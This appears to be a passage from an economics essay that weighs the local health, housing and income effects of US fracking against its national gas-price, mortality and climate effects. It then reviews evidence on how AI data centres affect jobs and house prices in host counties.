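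Because a ZIP code can cover a large rural area, Li and colleagues could not tell which residents lived 500 metres from a well and which lived ten kilometres away. They also did not estimate how many people died early or how much sooner, as Inside Climate News' *For the First Time, a Harvard Study Links Air Pollution From Fracking* points out. Adding up the harms of fracking requires both figures, because dying a week early is a much smaller loss than dying ten years early.

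Trickey, Chen and Sanghavi (2023), in *Hospitalisations for cardiovascular and respiratory disease among older adults*, used New York's ban on fracking to compare 36 ZIP codes in northern Pennsylvania, where drilling began between 2008 and 2010, with 60 similar ones in New York that did not touch the state line. By 2015, the Pennsylvania ZIP codes had 21.6 more hospital stays for heart failure per 1,000 older people than expected from the New York trend, and 11.8 more for heart attacks. With about 21,000 people on Medicare in the area, that is roughly 450 extra stays for heart failure in one year.

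Those numbers are surprisingly large compared with a 2.5 percent rise in deaths. They also kept growing after drilling in the area peaked in 2010 and 2011. Heart damage may build up slowly, or the two states' hospitals and populations may have been diverging for some other reason. Trickey and colleagues checked whether the rates had moved together before 2009, but that can't rule out a later divergence.

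Other estimates of deaths differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Ruohao Zhang and Neha Khanna used satellite data to track fine particles from Pennsylvania's shale gas wells and attributed about 20 deaths over seven years to those particles, according to Binghamton University's *Air pollution from fracking linked to deaths in Pennsylvania*. Boston University School of Public Health's *Air Pollution from Oil and Gas Production* (2023) estimates thousands of deaths, but for all oil and gas production nationwide, fracked or not. Some of that harm reaches states with little or no drilling, so comparing people near wells with people further away misses it.

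The evidence on childhood cancer is weaker. University of Pittsburgh researchers found that children living within a mile of a well were five to seven times as likely to develop lymphoma as children at least five miles away (Truthout, *Kids are 5 to 7 times more likely to develop lymphoma*). Lymphoma is rare in children, so a ratio like that can depend on only a few cases, and the researchers had not designed the study to establish cause. In Colorado, McKenzie and colleagues found more acute lymphocytic leukaemia near wells but no more non-Hodgkin lymphoma. *Public Health Effects of Fracking*, by the advocates Orenstein, Schettler and Steingraber (2026), argues that newer studies strengthen the case on both birth outcomes and childhood cancer. But researchers told a Colorado state panel that good engineering was managing the long-term risks well and that short-term exposure was the remaining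 problem (Kelley, 2026, *Colorado panel looks into chronic health risks near oil and gas production*).

### What buyers paid for a house near a well

House prices show how buyers weighed these risks against the money that drilling brought. Lucija Muehlenbachs, Elisheba Spiller and Christopher Timmins studied sales in 36 Pennsylvania counties. The American Economic Association's *Is shale gas drilling good for local communities?* (2015) describes how they combined three comparisons of prices: before and after drilling, near the gas well and far from it, and between houses with piped water and houses with their own water wells. They included only houses close to the edge of the piped network, because farmhouses and city terraces differ in too many other ways.

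Houses within 1 km of a new gas well lost 13 percent of their value if they had their own water well and gained 2 to 3 percent if they had piped water. On a $200,000 house, that is a loss of $26,000 or a gain of $4,000 to $6,000. The gain probably comes from royalties, which owners of either kind of house might receive, so the gap of 15 or 16 percentage points reflects how much the risk to well water lowered what buyers would pay. Other residents feared for their water too, and Hill and Ma cite research showing that Pennsylvanians spent about $19 million more on bottled water in 2010 because of shale gas.

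A lower house price can overstate an owner's loss. Companies usually pay a lump sum when an owner signs a lease, so a seller who received one may be better off despite the lower price. *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2014) found that new wells raised prices across a wider area, though the effect faded over time, while permits that companies had not yet used lowered prices. A town's average house price can therefore rise while some owners on its outskirts lose a tenth of the value of their main asset.

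### Harms that residents did not know about

Muehlenbachs and her co-authors had data on house prices but not on water quality. Prices reflect what buyers believe, and Pennsylvania's house buyers were probably wrong in places. They paid less for houses with private water wells, where the danger was well known, and slightly more for houses on piped water. Hill and Ma later found contamination in piped water, though only where gas wells stood near its source. They also checked whether mothers reacted to the gas wells. Mothers living within 0.5 km of one did, but those whose water source had one beside it behaved no differently from anyone else, presumably because they did not know it was there.

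The estimate that fracking cost households about $1,400 a year in quality of life leaves out any harm that residents did not know about, because Bartik and colleagues inferred it from residents' own choices. Residents could hear the trucks from the first day, but the main studies of births, water and deaths came out between 2017 and 2023, after drilling had peaked. Research on water was still coming out in October 2026, when the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Energy publishes two investigators' reports* (2026) announced an analysis of 97 samples from Pennsylvania wells, springs and streams that drilling may have affected. Currie warned in 2017 that the measured local benefits could shrink as home buyers learned about the health results.

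The fall in prices can also overstate the physical harm, if buyers feared contamination that never happened, though the sellers' losses were still real. Subtracting the whole cost of ill health from the $2,500 net gain would count some of it twice, because the $1,400 already includes whatever residents suspected at the time. Only the part they did not suspect is missing, and nobody has measured it.

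Even a large harm left out of the estimate might not change the average much. Suppose one household in twenty lives within 1 km of a well, and each, if fully informed, would pay another $5,000 a year to avoid the risk. The county's average gain would fall by $250, from $2,500 to $2,250. A household near the well that had gained the average $2,500 would be $2,500 a year worse off than if nobody had drilled, and a tenant there with no royalties and no drilling job would have lost more.

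## How large were the benefits spread over everyone else?

County comparisons cannot show how much fracking helped a family in Minneapolis, hundreds of miles from the nearest fracked well, whose heating bill fell when gas became cheaper. Such families vastly outnumber the households near wells, so even a small gain for each could outweigh all the effects in the drilling counties.

### A gain that reaches every county

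Economists who follow many counties over several years usually fit an equation of this kind:

income in county c in year t = place effect (c) + year effect (t) + b × drilling in c in year t + chance

The place effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a county, such as its distance from a city, and the year effect for whatever changes everywhere at once, such as a recession. With both included, b is the extra income that goes with drilling.

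Suppose that cheaper gas leaves people in every county $150 a year better off, and that people in drilled counties gain a further $500 each from wages and royalties. Income rises by $650 a head in drilled counties and by $150 in the others. The year effect absorbs the $150, which the regression can't distinguish from any other nationwide rise in income, and b is $500, the difference between the gains in drilled counties and those in the rest.

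The error comes when someone uses b to work out a national total. If 5 percent of Americans live in drilled counties, the average gain per person is

0.05 × $650 + 0.95 × $150 = $175

Scaling up b gives only 0.05 × $500 = $25. For 320 million people, that is $8 billion a year instead of $56 billion.

Macroeconomists call this the "missing intercept" problem, because b gives the slope of the line that relates drilling to income but says nothing about the line's height. The economist Benjamin Moll sets out the algebra in his lecture slides, *From Cross-section to Aggregates*:

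y = α + βx + γX

For fracking, y is a region's income, x is its own drilling and X is the average drilling across all regions. If drilling increases by one unit in every region, income changes by β + γ. But X is the same for every region in any one year, so the year effect absorbs γX and estimating the equation gives only β.

The missing term can be negative, for example when a boom in one region draws workers away from others. An economist could then estimate a sizable positive b even if the drilled counties had gained nothing and the undrilled ones had lost.

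Moll doubts that a general solution exists. In *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025) try to recover γ from how regional economies move together over time. They learned little about the national effect of government spending from yearly data on US states, but got a much clearer estimate of how stock market wealth affects employment from quarterly data on counties. Fracking researchers have mostly modelled the national gas market instead, or looked for something besides drilling that exposed some places more than others.

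### Money that crossed county lines

Some gains reach well beyond the drilled county but not the whole country. *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks* (Feyrer, Mansur and Sacerdote, 2017) found that each $1 million of new oil and gas production raised wages in the producing county by $80,000 and royalty and business income by $132,000. Within 100 miles, the gains were $257,000 and $286,000. The county therefore received about 21 cents of each dollar, and the region, including the county, about 54 cents.

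In their 2015 draft of *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks*, the three economists related each year's change in a county's wages to the value of oil and gas from wells that opened that year, controlling for place and year effects. Drillers may have gone first to counties where land or labour was cheap, so the economists predicted each county's production from the timing of drilling across its whole shale formation. They then drew wider and wider circles around each county and added up the production and income inside. In the draft, the wage gain stopped growing at about 100 miles, roughly the distance that workers would commute.

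These spillovers are one reason Bartik and colleagues' comparison of counties over the same shale probably understates the local gain. If a drilled county gains $500 a head and the county next door gains $200 a head from residents who commute to jobs in the drilled county, the comparison shows a gain of only $300 a head.

The size of the spillovers is in dispute. James and Smith (2020), in their comment on *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks*, point out that producing counties tend to lie close together, so a county with wells usually also earns money from wells next door. The circle method wrongly attributes that money to the county's own wells. After allowing for this, they found smaller effects. In an earlier version, James and Smith (2018), the effects reached no further than 60 to 80 miles.

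In their reply, Feyrer, Mansur and Sacerdote (2020) accepted that this was probably the right way to measure the effect of wells on their own county. But adding similar controls to their own method changed their results little. Their simulations also suggested that James and Smith's method understates the effect when counties differ greatly in population, as American counties do. Both sides accept that income from wells spreads to other counties.

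The benefits may spread further than a circle drawn around the wells would show. Diemer (2026), in *Spatial Diffusion of Local Economic Shocks in Social Networks*, used data on online friendships to identify counties with close ties to fracking areas, however distant. Wages in a county rose by about a third of a dollar for every dollar of energy produced in the places where its residents had friends. Most of this came from fracking workers who travelled to the wells temporarily and took their pay home.

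Feyrer and colleagues also estimated that new production added as many as 640,000 jobs nationally and lowered unemployment by 0.43 percentage points during the recession that began in 2007. They scaled up the local results and assumed that drilling had no effect on the rest of the economy, which amounts to setting γ at zero. That assumption is more believable for a deep recession, when drillers could hire people who had no other work, than for normal times.

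### The price of gas without fracking

The best estimate of the diffuse gain comes from Hausman and Kellogg's *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas* (2015), which models the whole US gas market. The wholesale price, adjusted for inflation, fell from $8.00 per thousand cubic feet in 2007 to $3.82 in 2013. Hausman and Kellogg estimate that industry and power stations would have bought less gas in 2013 than in 2007 even at the same price, so gas would have become somewhat cheaper even without fracking.

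The two economists first estimated how strongly buyers and drillers respond to the price of gas, using price changes caused by earlier cold weather in other regions. Comparing prices with consumption would have misled them, because a cold month raises both. A harsh January in New England depletes the country's stored gas and raises the price in Texas for months afterwards, even if Texas has a mild winter. Any cut in Texans' gas use must then be a response to the price. By this method, a lasting 10 percent price rise reduces gas use by about 2 percent in homes, 5 percent in power stations and 6 percent in industry, and leads companies to drill about 8 percent more wells.

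Hausman and Kellogg then drew supply and demand curves for 2007 and 2013, fitting each pair to that year's price and quantity. To estimate the price buyers would have paid in 2013 if supply had never expanded, they found where the 2007 supply curve meets the 2013 demand curve, after allowing for trade with Canada and Mexico. That price was $7.33. In the model, the 2013 price with the expansion was $3.88, so the supply boom had lowered it by $3.45, or 47 percent.

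Buyers gained about $74 billion a year in consumer surplus, equivalent to saving $3.45 per thousand cubic feet on about 21 trillion cubic feet of gas. Power stations gained $25 billion, industry $22 billion, households $17 billion, and shops, offices and other commercial users $11 billion.

Gas producers as a whole lost. A well costs a lot to drill and almost nothing to run, so owners of old wells kept pumping at the lower price. Hausman and Kellogg estimated that wells drilled by 2007 were still producing 717 billion cubic feet a month in 2013. At $3.45 less per thousand cubic feet, their owners lost about $30 billion a year. New wells added only $4 billion to producers' gains, because much of what they earned went to pay for the drilling. The net gain was

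$74 billion − $30 billion + $4 billion = $48 billion a year

That is about $150 a head, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, before any environmental costs.

The estimated responses to price are imprecise, so Hausman and Kellogg repeated the calculation with larger and smaller responses. Buyers' gains ranged from $45 billion to $93 billion and producers' losses from $8 billion to $40 billion, but the total stayed between $37 billion and $56 billion. The total varied less because a larger fall in price mostly moves more money from producers to buyers.

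The annual gain is very large compared with what the drilling counties received. In a working paper, Bartik and colleagues valued the total gain to the 65 counties they studied, over all future years, at $44 billion to $64 billion. The local and national figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Royalties from a new well, for example, count as income in the local figure and as producers' gains in the national one.

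### How widely buyers shared the gain

Only part of the saving of $150 a head reached people as lower gas bills. Regulated gas suppliers passed on the whole fall in the wholesale price, and Hausman and Kellogg estimate that the boom cut household gas bills by $13 billion a year. Households also used more gas because it was cheaper, which raised their gain to $17 billion, or a little over $50 a head. Cheaper gas also lowered the price of electricity, especially when demand was high and in regions with few coal-fired power stations.

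Some of industry's $22 billion was much more concentrated. American fertiliser makers turn natural gas into ammonia, which sells at a world price. Their costs fell but their prices did not, so the companies kept nearly all the gain. The same happened with polyethylene, a common plastic. Fertiliser companies more than tripled their investment between 2007 and 2012, and their workforce grew by 8.6 percent.

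The effect on manufacturing jobs more generally depends on how employment would have changed without cheap gas. Between 2007 and 2012, employment fell by 13.1 percent in the industries that used the most gas and by 16.5 percent in the others. If both groups would otherwise have shrunk at the same rate, cheap gas raised employment in the gas-heavy industries by 3.4 percent. But over the five years before the boom, those industries had shrunk by 5.7 percentage points more than the others. If that gap would have continued, the effect was 9.1 percent. These estimates amount to 24,000 and 65,000 extra jobs, out of roughly 11 million in manufacturing.

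Buyers gained in every region. The largest gain was $432 a head in Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas, where industry and power stations burn a lot of gas. The gain was $190 in the cold states of New England, and the smallest was $167, in the coastal and inland states from Delaware to Florida. These are gains to gas users in each region, and some will have passed to shareholders and customers elsewhere.

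### The producers who lost

Losses among producers were far more uneven. The entries below show the estimated change in producer surplus (what producers receive above the cost of drilling and running their wells) for the ten states that produced the most gas. The state estimates are rougher than the national one.

| State | Change, $ billion a year | Change, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −8.3 | −35 |
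| Wyoming | −3.8 | −48 |
| New Mexico | −3.0 | −52 |
| Oklahoma | −2.5 | −36 |
| Colorado | −1.6 | −32 |
| Louisiana | −0.6 | −12 |
| Utah | −0.5 | −34 |
| West Virginia | +0.5 | +51 |
| Arkansas | +1.1 | +104 |
| Pennsylvania | +5.4 | +758 |

Pennsylvania had little gas production before the boom and therefore little to lose. Texas, where modern fracking began, lost the most because it had the most old wells. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people, so its loss came to more than $6,000 per person. Much of it must have fallen on companies and shareholders elsewhere, but owners of mineral rights and states that tax gas production also lose when the price falls.

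These losses are concentrated, but studies of people living near fracked wells cannot measure them because many of the losers live far from any shale. The losses can even make fracking look better than it was. A comparison of Pennsylvania with Wyoming, for example, would count Wyoming's loss as part of Pennsylvania's gain from fracking. Coal and nuclear power stations also had to sell electricity at lower prices. Hausman and Kellogg thought some of them might close in the long run, but did not estimate their losses.

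The split between buyers and producers also depends on trade policy. Gas is expensive to ship overseas because companies have to chill it into a liquid first, so most of the boom's output stayed in the US. Hausman and Kellogg simulated US exports of 9.2 billion cubic feet a day, the capacity that regulators had approved by early 2015. American buyers would lose $11.5 billion a year and American producers would gain $11.6 billion. With exports of 24.6 billion cubic feet a day, the capacity of all the approved and proposed terminals, buyers would lose $31 billion a year and producers would gain $35 billion. Trade policy could therefore make the benefits of fracking much less diffuse while barely changing the national total.

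The account also leaves out oil. The same technology raised US oil production by almost half between 2007 and 2013. Oil trades on a world market, so any fall in its price would have helped drivers in Germany as well as in Ohio.

### Fewer deaths in winter

Cheaper heating may also have saved lives. More people die in winter, partly because cold strains the heart and lungs, and people who cannot afford their heating bills keep their homes colder. Because the price of gas fell nationwide, *The Mortality Effects of Winter Heating Prices* (Chirakijja, Jayachandran and Ong, 2023) measures the effect by comparing counties where nearly every home uses gas heating with counties where almost none does. When gas becomes cheaper relative to electricity, heating costs fall much more in the gas-heated counties.

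The three economists multiplied the share of homes in each county that used gas for heating in 2000 by the national price of gas relative to electricity. Because they used national prices and a share from the start of the period, a county's later economic troubles could not affect either. They then related this measure of heating costs to deaths between November and March from 2000 to 2010, controlling for pollution, humidity, temperature, unemployment and house prices.

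A 10 percent fall in the heating price reduced winter deaths by about 0.3 percent. The estimate for the whole country follows in a few steps:

- The price of gas relative to electricity fell by 42 percent between 2005 and 2010, which implies 1.7 percent fewer winter deaths in homes with gas heating.
- About 58 percent of American households heat with gas, so winter deaths nationally fell by about 1.0 percent.
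- Spread over the whole year, that is about 0.4 percent of all deaths, or 12,500 a year.

Several checks support the link with cold homes. The price of heating had almost no effect on deaths in the warmer months, or on deaths from causes that do not normally rise in winter. The effect was stronger in colder months, and most of the deaths prevented were from heart and lung disease. The estimated reduction in deaths stayed about the same when the economists included the following months, so cheap heating did more than delay deaths by a few weeks. The reduction also seems to have been larger in poor counties, though the difference was clear on only two of the four measures of poverty.

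The estimate of 12,500 probably overstates fracking's effect. Gas was unusually expensive in 2005, partly because hurricanes had disrupted production in the Gulf of Mexico, so some of the later fall in price was a return to normal. Hausman and Kellogg's figures imply that extra supply caused about 83 percent of the fall between 2007 and 2013, and applying that share would reduce the estimate to roughly 10,000. However, the method misses any lives that cheap gas saved by making electric heating cheaper. This is the missing intercept again, because the time effect absorbs a fall in the price of electricity that happens everywhere.

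Chirakijja and colleagues estimate the benefit at about $103 billion, valuing each year of life at $369,000. If that covers a single year's deaths, it assumes that each person saved lived about 22 years longer, which seems long for people at risk of dying from a cold house. If they each lived five years longer, the benefit would be about $23 billion. Some of this benefit may already be counted in the $17 billion that households gained from cheaper gas, since people who know that a cold house is dangerous will pay more to heat it.

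Li and colleagues found a 2.5 percent higher risk of death among older people living closest to wells. Lower heating costs reduced deaths in gas-heated homes by roughly 0.7 percent over a whole year. The harm was therefore several times larger for each person affected, but the benefit reached more than half of all households. Chirakijja and colleagues do not claim to know whether the harm or the benefit was larger for the country as a whole.

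Fracking probably also saved lives by making the air cleaner, as power stations switched from coal to gas, which releases much less sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, fine particles and mercury when burned. Any lives saved this way would be in addition to the 12,500, because Chirakijja and colleagues held local air pollution constant. People downwind of coal-fired power stations would have gained most. Hausman and Kellogg did not put a value on this benefit or on the pollution from wells, pipelines and trucks, because there was too little data on air quality.

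### What fracking did to the climate in 2013

Whether fracking helped or harmed the climate depends partly on what the gas replaced. Gas reduces emissions when it replaces coal, but increases them when it replaces wind or nuclear power, or when people burn it only because it is cheap. Methane, the main component of natural gas, also leaks from wells and pipelines, and Hausman and Kellogg count each ton as warming the planet as much as 34 tons of carbon dioxide.

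They worked out the climate cost for 2013 under the most and least favourable assumptions, using the US government's estimate at the time of $40 of damage per ton of carbon dioxide.

| | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Coal that US power stations stopped burning | Nobody burned it | Other countries burned all of it |
| Change in carbon dioxide, million tons | −70 from power stations, +130 from other users | +340 |
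| Share of gas that leaked | 0.42 percent | 7.9 percent |
| Extra methane, million tons | 0.5 | 11 |
| Climate cost, $ billion a year | 3 | 28 |

Even under the most favourable assumptions, fracking harmed the climate, because homes, businesses and factories burned more gas once it was cheap. By contrast, Newell and Raimi's simulations, which Hausman and Kellogg cite, show US emissions from burning fuel falling, though the overall effect is unclear once methane leaks are included.

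If a ton of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage, the climate cost would offset 6 to 58 percent of the $48 billion gain. Under the least favourable assumptions, damage of about $69 a ton would cancel the whole gain.

Methane leaks can remove most of the climate advantage of gas over coal. Suppose companies extract 100 tons of methane and 7.9 tons escape. Burning the other 92.1 tons releases about 253 tons of carbon dioxide, and the leaked methane causes as much warming as another 269 tons, so the leak roughly doubles the harm. A gas-fired power station emits about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a coal-fired one about 1.0. A 7.9 percent leak would raise the gas figure to the equivalent of nearly 0.9, while a 0.42 percent leak would raise it to only 0.45.

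The highest estimate may not be typical, since leaks vary widely between companies and sites. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) cites a US Department of Energy analysis that includes both leaks and the methane that escapes from coal mines. The analysis puts gas at 0.49 kilograms and coal at 1.12, so gas emits less than half as much as coal, almost the same ratio as when only burning is counted.

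### Lower emissions first, higher emissions later

All of these figures describe one year. Acemoglu and colleagues study the following decades, when the main effect may come through research. Their model has three sources of electricity (coal, gas, and clean energy such as wind and solar) and a limited number of scientists who can improve either fossil-fuel power stations or clean technology.

In the short run, a boom in gas has two opposing effects. Power companies switch from coal to gas, which lowers the carbon released per unit of electricity. Electricity also becomes cheaper, so people use more of it. After fitting the model to the US electricity sector, the economists doubled the productivity of gas extraction, which roughly matches the fall in the price of gas relative to coal. Carbon per unit fell by 11.5 percent and electricity use rose by 8.0 percent:

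0.885 × 1.080 = 0.956

Emissions therefore fell by about 4.5 percent. Studies of how power stations responded to gas prices also find a fall. Cullen and Mansur estimated that the price fall between 2008 and 2012 cut carbon per unit by 10 percent, while Linn and Muehlenbachs' results imply about 4 percent. These findings are consistent with Hausman and Kellogg's most favourable case, in which emissions from power stations also fell. The overall increase they estimated came from homes, businesses and factories, which Acemoglu and colleagues' main calculations do not cover.

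The long run looks worse because gas makes fossil-fuel electricity cheaper, which makes it more profitable to improve gas turbines and less profitable to improve wind turbines. Scientists move to fossil-fuel research, clean technology progresses more slowly, and each year's delay makes it harder for clean technology to compete the next year. From 2023 onwards, emissions from US electricity in the model are higher than they would have been without the boom, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35 percent higher.

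Without strong support for clean energy, the boom can stop the switch to clean power altogether, which the economists call a "fossil-fuel trap". The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that greatly increased US subsidies for clean energy, would avoid the trap if it were permanent, although the switch would still come later than without fracking. Congress cut much of that support in 2025, so the outcome may lie between the two scenarios.

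Nobody can observe the change of sign in 2023, because the emissions of a country without fracking exist only in the model. Researchers can, however, check the effect on inventions. Between 2009 and 2016, renewable energy fell from 1.9 to 0.8 percent of US patent applications, and the number of green energy patents filed by American inventors fell from 2,955 to 860 a year. The model also comes close to the actual ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents before and after the boom. *Does the shale gas revolution hinder clean energy innovation?* (2026) uses patents from 1978 to 2018 and also concludes that the boom lowered this ratio.

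The timing could have another explanation, though. Renewable patents also fell sharply relative to fossil-fuel patents in France and Germany, which do not extract shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that European inventors sell to American customers, and that Russian gas also became more plentiful in Europe. But a cause that had little to do with gas, such as China's rapidly growing production of renewable energy equipment, could also explain a fall in several countries at once. The economists acknowledge that growth, and say their results describe the effect of the boom and should not serve as a forecast.

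Overall, they estimate that the boom made Americans worse off by the equivalent of 1.5 percent of consumption every year, or 0.4 percent if the 2022 subsidies had been permanent. These figures count damage over 400 years and give full weight to harm outside the United States. If Americans cared only about damage at home, the boom would be close to neutral, with a gain of 0.1 percent. The loss would also become a gain if people discounted future welfare by more than about 2 percent a year simply because it lies in the future.

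Hausman and Kellogg estimated a gain of a third of 1 percent of GDP, so a long-run loss of 1.5 percent of consumption would be several times larger. But the loss is much less certain than the gain, because it depends on assumptions about scientists, subsidies and energy prices far beyond 2100. Changing the model's main assumptions produces losses of 0.6 to 2.5 percent, or up to 4.4 percent if climate damage is twice as severe.

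It is also a loss under the policies the United States actually had. The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with subsidies for clean research far larger than the actual ones, and larger still during the boom. Switching to that policy would have raised welfare by 1.6 percent without fracking and 3.3 percent with it. By this estimate, fracking roughly doubled the welfare lost to weak climate policy.

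## What have data centres done to the places that host them?

Data centres have so far modestly raised employment in the counties that host them, mostly in and around cities, while homes close to the larger sites have lost a little value. That evidence comes mainly from data centres much smaller than the ones companies are now building for AI, and economists have already revised some of it heavily.

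### How far the likeness to drilling goes

The Financial Times column *Is AI the new fracking?* argued in April 2026 that it was, mainly because public opposition to the two looked so similar. Worries about electricity prices, water and jobs had stopped or stalled $156 billion of data centre projects in 2025.

Data centres do physically resemble shale development. A large campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion and draws 100 to 500 megawatts around the clock, according to Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026). One large site can use as much power as 80,000 homes. Construction crews arrive and later leave, as they do in a shale county, and most of the people who use the product live somewhere else. The sites also cluster. The National Association of Realtors (2026) found no mapped data centre in 92 percent of US counties, while two counties in Northern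 Virginia, Loudoun and Prince William, had about 19 percent of all mapped data centres.

Data centres lack the features that made fracking profitable for its neighbours. Owners of mineral rights near a well collect royalties, but a data centre stands on land bought from one or a few owners, and their neighbours have nothing to sell. It also needs few workers once it is open. Bahar and Wright put the staff of a large campus at 50 to 200, roughly one job for every $10 million invested. The main local substitute for royalties is tax revenue, since a campus can become one of a county's largest taxpayers, but states have given up much of that revenue to attract the companies. Virginia's sales tax exemption alone cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*.

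The main difference for researchers is still that companies choose their sites. They look for high-voltage power lines, fibre-optic cable, land they can get permission to build on and sometimes water, then compare prices and tax breaks. Places with all of these tend to be doing well already.

The kinds of places that host data centres may be changing. farmdoc daily (2026), citing the Pew Research Center, reports that 87 percent of existing data centres are in urban areas, but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas and 39 percent are in counties that have none. In *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) calculate that sites that opened between 2010 and 2023 had an average capacity of 21 megawatts, compared with about 100 for those opening between 2024 and 2030. They did not find that data centres go systematically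 to poorer or less white neighbourhoods. An economist quoted in Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* describes the newest locations as lower-income than earlier ones. Both can be right, because the paper compares host neighbourhoods with the rest of the country, while the economist compares new hosts with earlier ones.

### Jobs, in places that were growing anyway

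Private employment grew by 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007 in counties that later received a large data centre, against 7.8 percent in other counties. An ordinary comparison of counties before and after the opening therefore overstates the job gains from data centres. Bahar and Wright found a 15 percent gain in total employment with such a comparison and 4.2 percent with their preferred method.

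That method, called synthetic control, builds a separate comparison for every host county. Suppose a county's employment grew by 2 percent a year before its data centre opened. The economists search similar-sized counties that have no data centre for a weighted mixture, such as 50 percent of one county, 30 percent of another and 20 percent of a third, whose employment followed nearly the same path. They use the mixture's later employment to estimate what would have happened in the host county without the data centre. They did this for 93 counties that received their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024.

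Since then they have roughly doubled the number of facilities in their sample and changed the comparison group. It now consists of places where a company announced a data centre and then cancelled it. These places must also have had the power, land and fibre to attract one. The results changed a good deal.

| | Version of May 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | About 770 | About 1,500 |
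| Comparison | Weighted mixture of counties without a large data centre | Places with one of 52 cancelled projects |
| Main effects on jobs | All private jobs +4 to 5 percent; information sector +22 percent | Data processing +56 percent; telecommunications +43 percent |
| Extra jobs in a typical host county | 4,400, of which 500 in information | 100 to 200 |
| Wages | +3 percent | No change |
| House prices | +2 percent, which could be chance | +2 to 5 percent |

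The drop from 4,400 jobs to between 100 and 200 overstates the revision, because the new figure appears to cover only data processing and telecommunications. The closer comparison is with the 500 information jobs, and the cut is still large. Bahar and Wright had called the information-sector result their least settled finding. The revised version also no longer shows a wage gain, which matters more. In the earlier version, workers who kept their jobs were earning 3.3 percent more after six years, which suggested that employers were competing for staff as they did in the fracking counties.

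Cancelled projects are a better comparison in principle, but 52 is a small sample. A company may also cancel because the local economy is weakening or residents fought the plan, and either could make places with cancelled projects differ from the hosts.

The type of owner mattered in both versions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build "hyperscale" campuses for their own computing, while "colocation" firms rent space to customers elsewhere. In the May version, information jobs rose by about 43 percent in counties with only hyperscale sites and did not rise in counties with only colocation sites. Bahar and Wright suggest that hyperscale operators draw in nearby suppliers, such as firms that lay and maintain fibre. Hyperscale counties started with very small information sectors, so the 43 percent increase was only about 290 jobs.

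### Using old cables to predict new buildings

Alvarez, Argente and two colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to find an equivalent of shale, something that drew data centres to a county but had nothing to do with its current prospects. They multiplied each county's distance from the long-haul fibre network by data centre revenue growth in China, and its 1980 share of the nation's urban college population by that growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. If the industry was expanding everywhere, counties near a cable or with many graduates should have received more of the American expansion. The economists then related local outcomes only to the part of each county's data centre growth that these numbers predicted.

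The results cover changes from 1995 to 2020. For each 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data centre revenue, the estimated effects were:

- total employment up 3.9 percent, and data-processing employment up 29 percent;
- the number of businesses up 6.2 percent;
- total wages and the number of tax returns each up 5.9 percent;
- total income up 8.2 percent;
- house prices up by 17.7 percent of their 1995 level.

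Total wages and the number of tax returns rose by the same proportion, so wages per return did not rise. Income per return rose by about 2 percent, presumably from property, investments and businesses. The counties grew more than their households' incomes did. The arrival of newcomers cast the same doubt on the county figures for fracking.

A more basic reason for caution is that the prediction of where data centres are located comes almost entirely from the 1980 college population, not from distance to a cable. Cities with many graduates in 1980 have since grown and become more expensive for many reasons besides data centres. When Alvarez and colleagues measured the effect of having any data centre at all, they estimated an employment gain of nearly 20 percent, which is hard to believe for buildings that employ so few people. Comparing counties only with others in the same state cut the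 main employment estimate to 2.6 percent, no longer distinguishable from zero, although the gains in income, house prices and data-processing jobs remained.

The four economists have since replaced both features. In their newer version, Alvarez and colleagues predict data centre locations from terrain that made long cable routes cheap to build, often along old railway lines, and from points where a data centre can connect to the fibre. As an important check, they show that these do not systematically predict how counties fared before the industry expanded. They still find that employment, income and wages rise, but the published estimates run only to 2020, before companies began building for AI on today's scale.

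### Little sign of gains in the countryside

Planned sites are going to rural counties, where the evidence for local gains is weakest. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer run. Metropolitan counties gained 4.1 percent in employment and 5.5 percent in wages, while gains in less populous counties were negligible.

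Their explanation is that a city already has the electricians, engineers and equipment suppliers that a data centre hires, while a rural county has to bring them in. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* adds that unemployment fell slightly in rural host counties, and that local governments there may still gain tax revenue. Alvarez and colleagues object that Yue and Zeng's design does not account for companies choosing places that were about to grow. If companies did choose such places, the estimated urban gains are too large, but this is no reason to think the rural estimates are too small.

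Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, found even less in Texas. He used quarterly employment figures for all 254 counties up to 2024 and found no net change in information jobs. He estimated 153 extra jobs in data processing, within the 100 to 200 that Bahar and Wright now report, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The only clear effect was about 195 extra jobs in non-residential building for each opening.

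Hicks also suspects that some of the apparent job gains are reclassifications. Since 2010, American telephone and cable carriers have lost 294,000 jobs while data processing has gained 256,000, and he thinks many of these are the same people at the same companies, now counted in a different official category. That could inflate the 56 percent rise in data-processing jobs. But reclassification can't explain the whole rise, because Bahar and Wright found that telecommunications jobs rose in the host counties too.

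### Houses next door and houses across the county

County house prices rise in most of these studies, but prices close to a large data centre seem to fall. Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, compared homes within 1.5 miles of a new site in Virginia or Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away. She found almost no effect on average, because small sites made no difference. Prices fell by 1.3 to 1.8 percent around mid-size and large sites, and rents fell by a similar amount. Buyers may pay less because of fears about the future, but tenants pay to live there now, so the fall in rents probably reflects something residents already notice.

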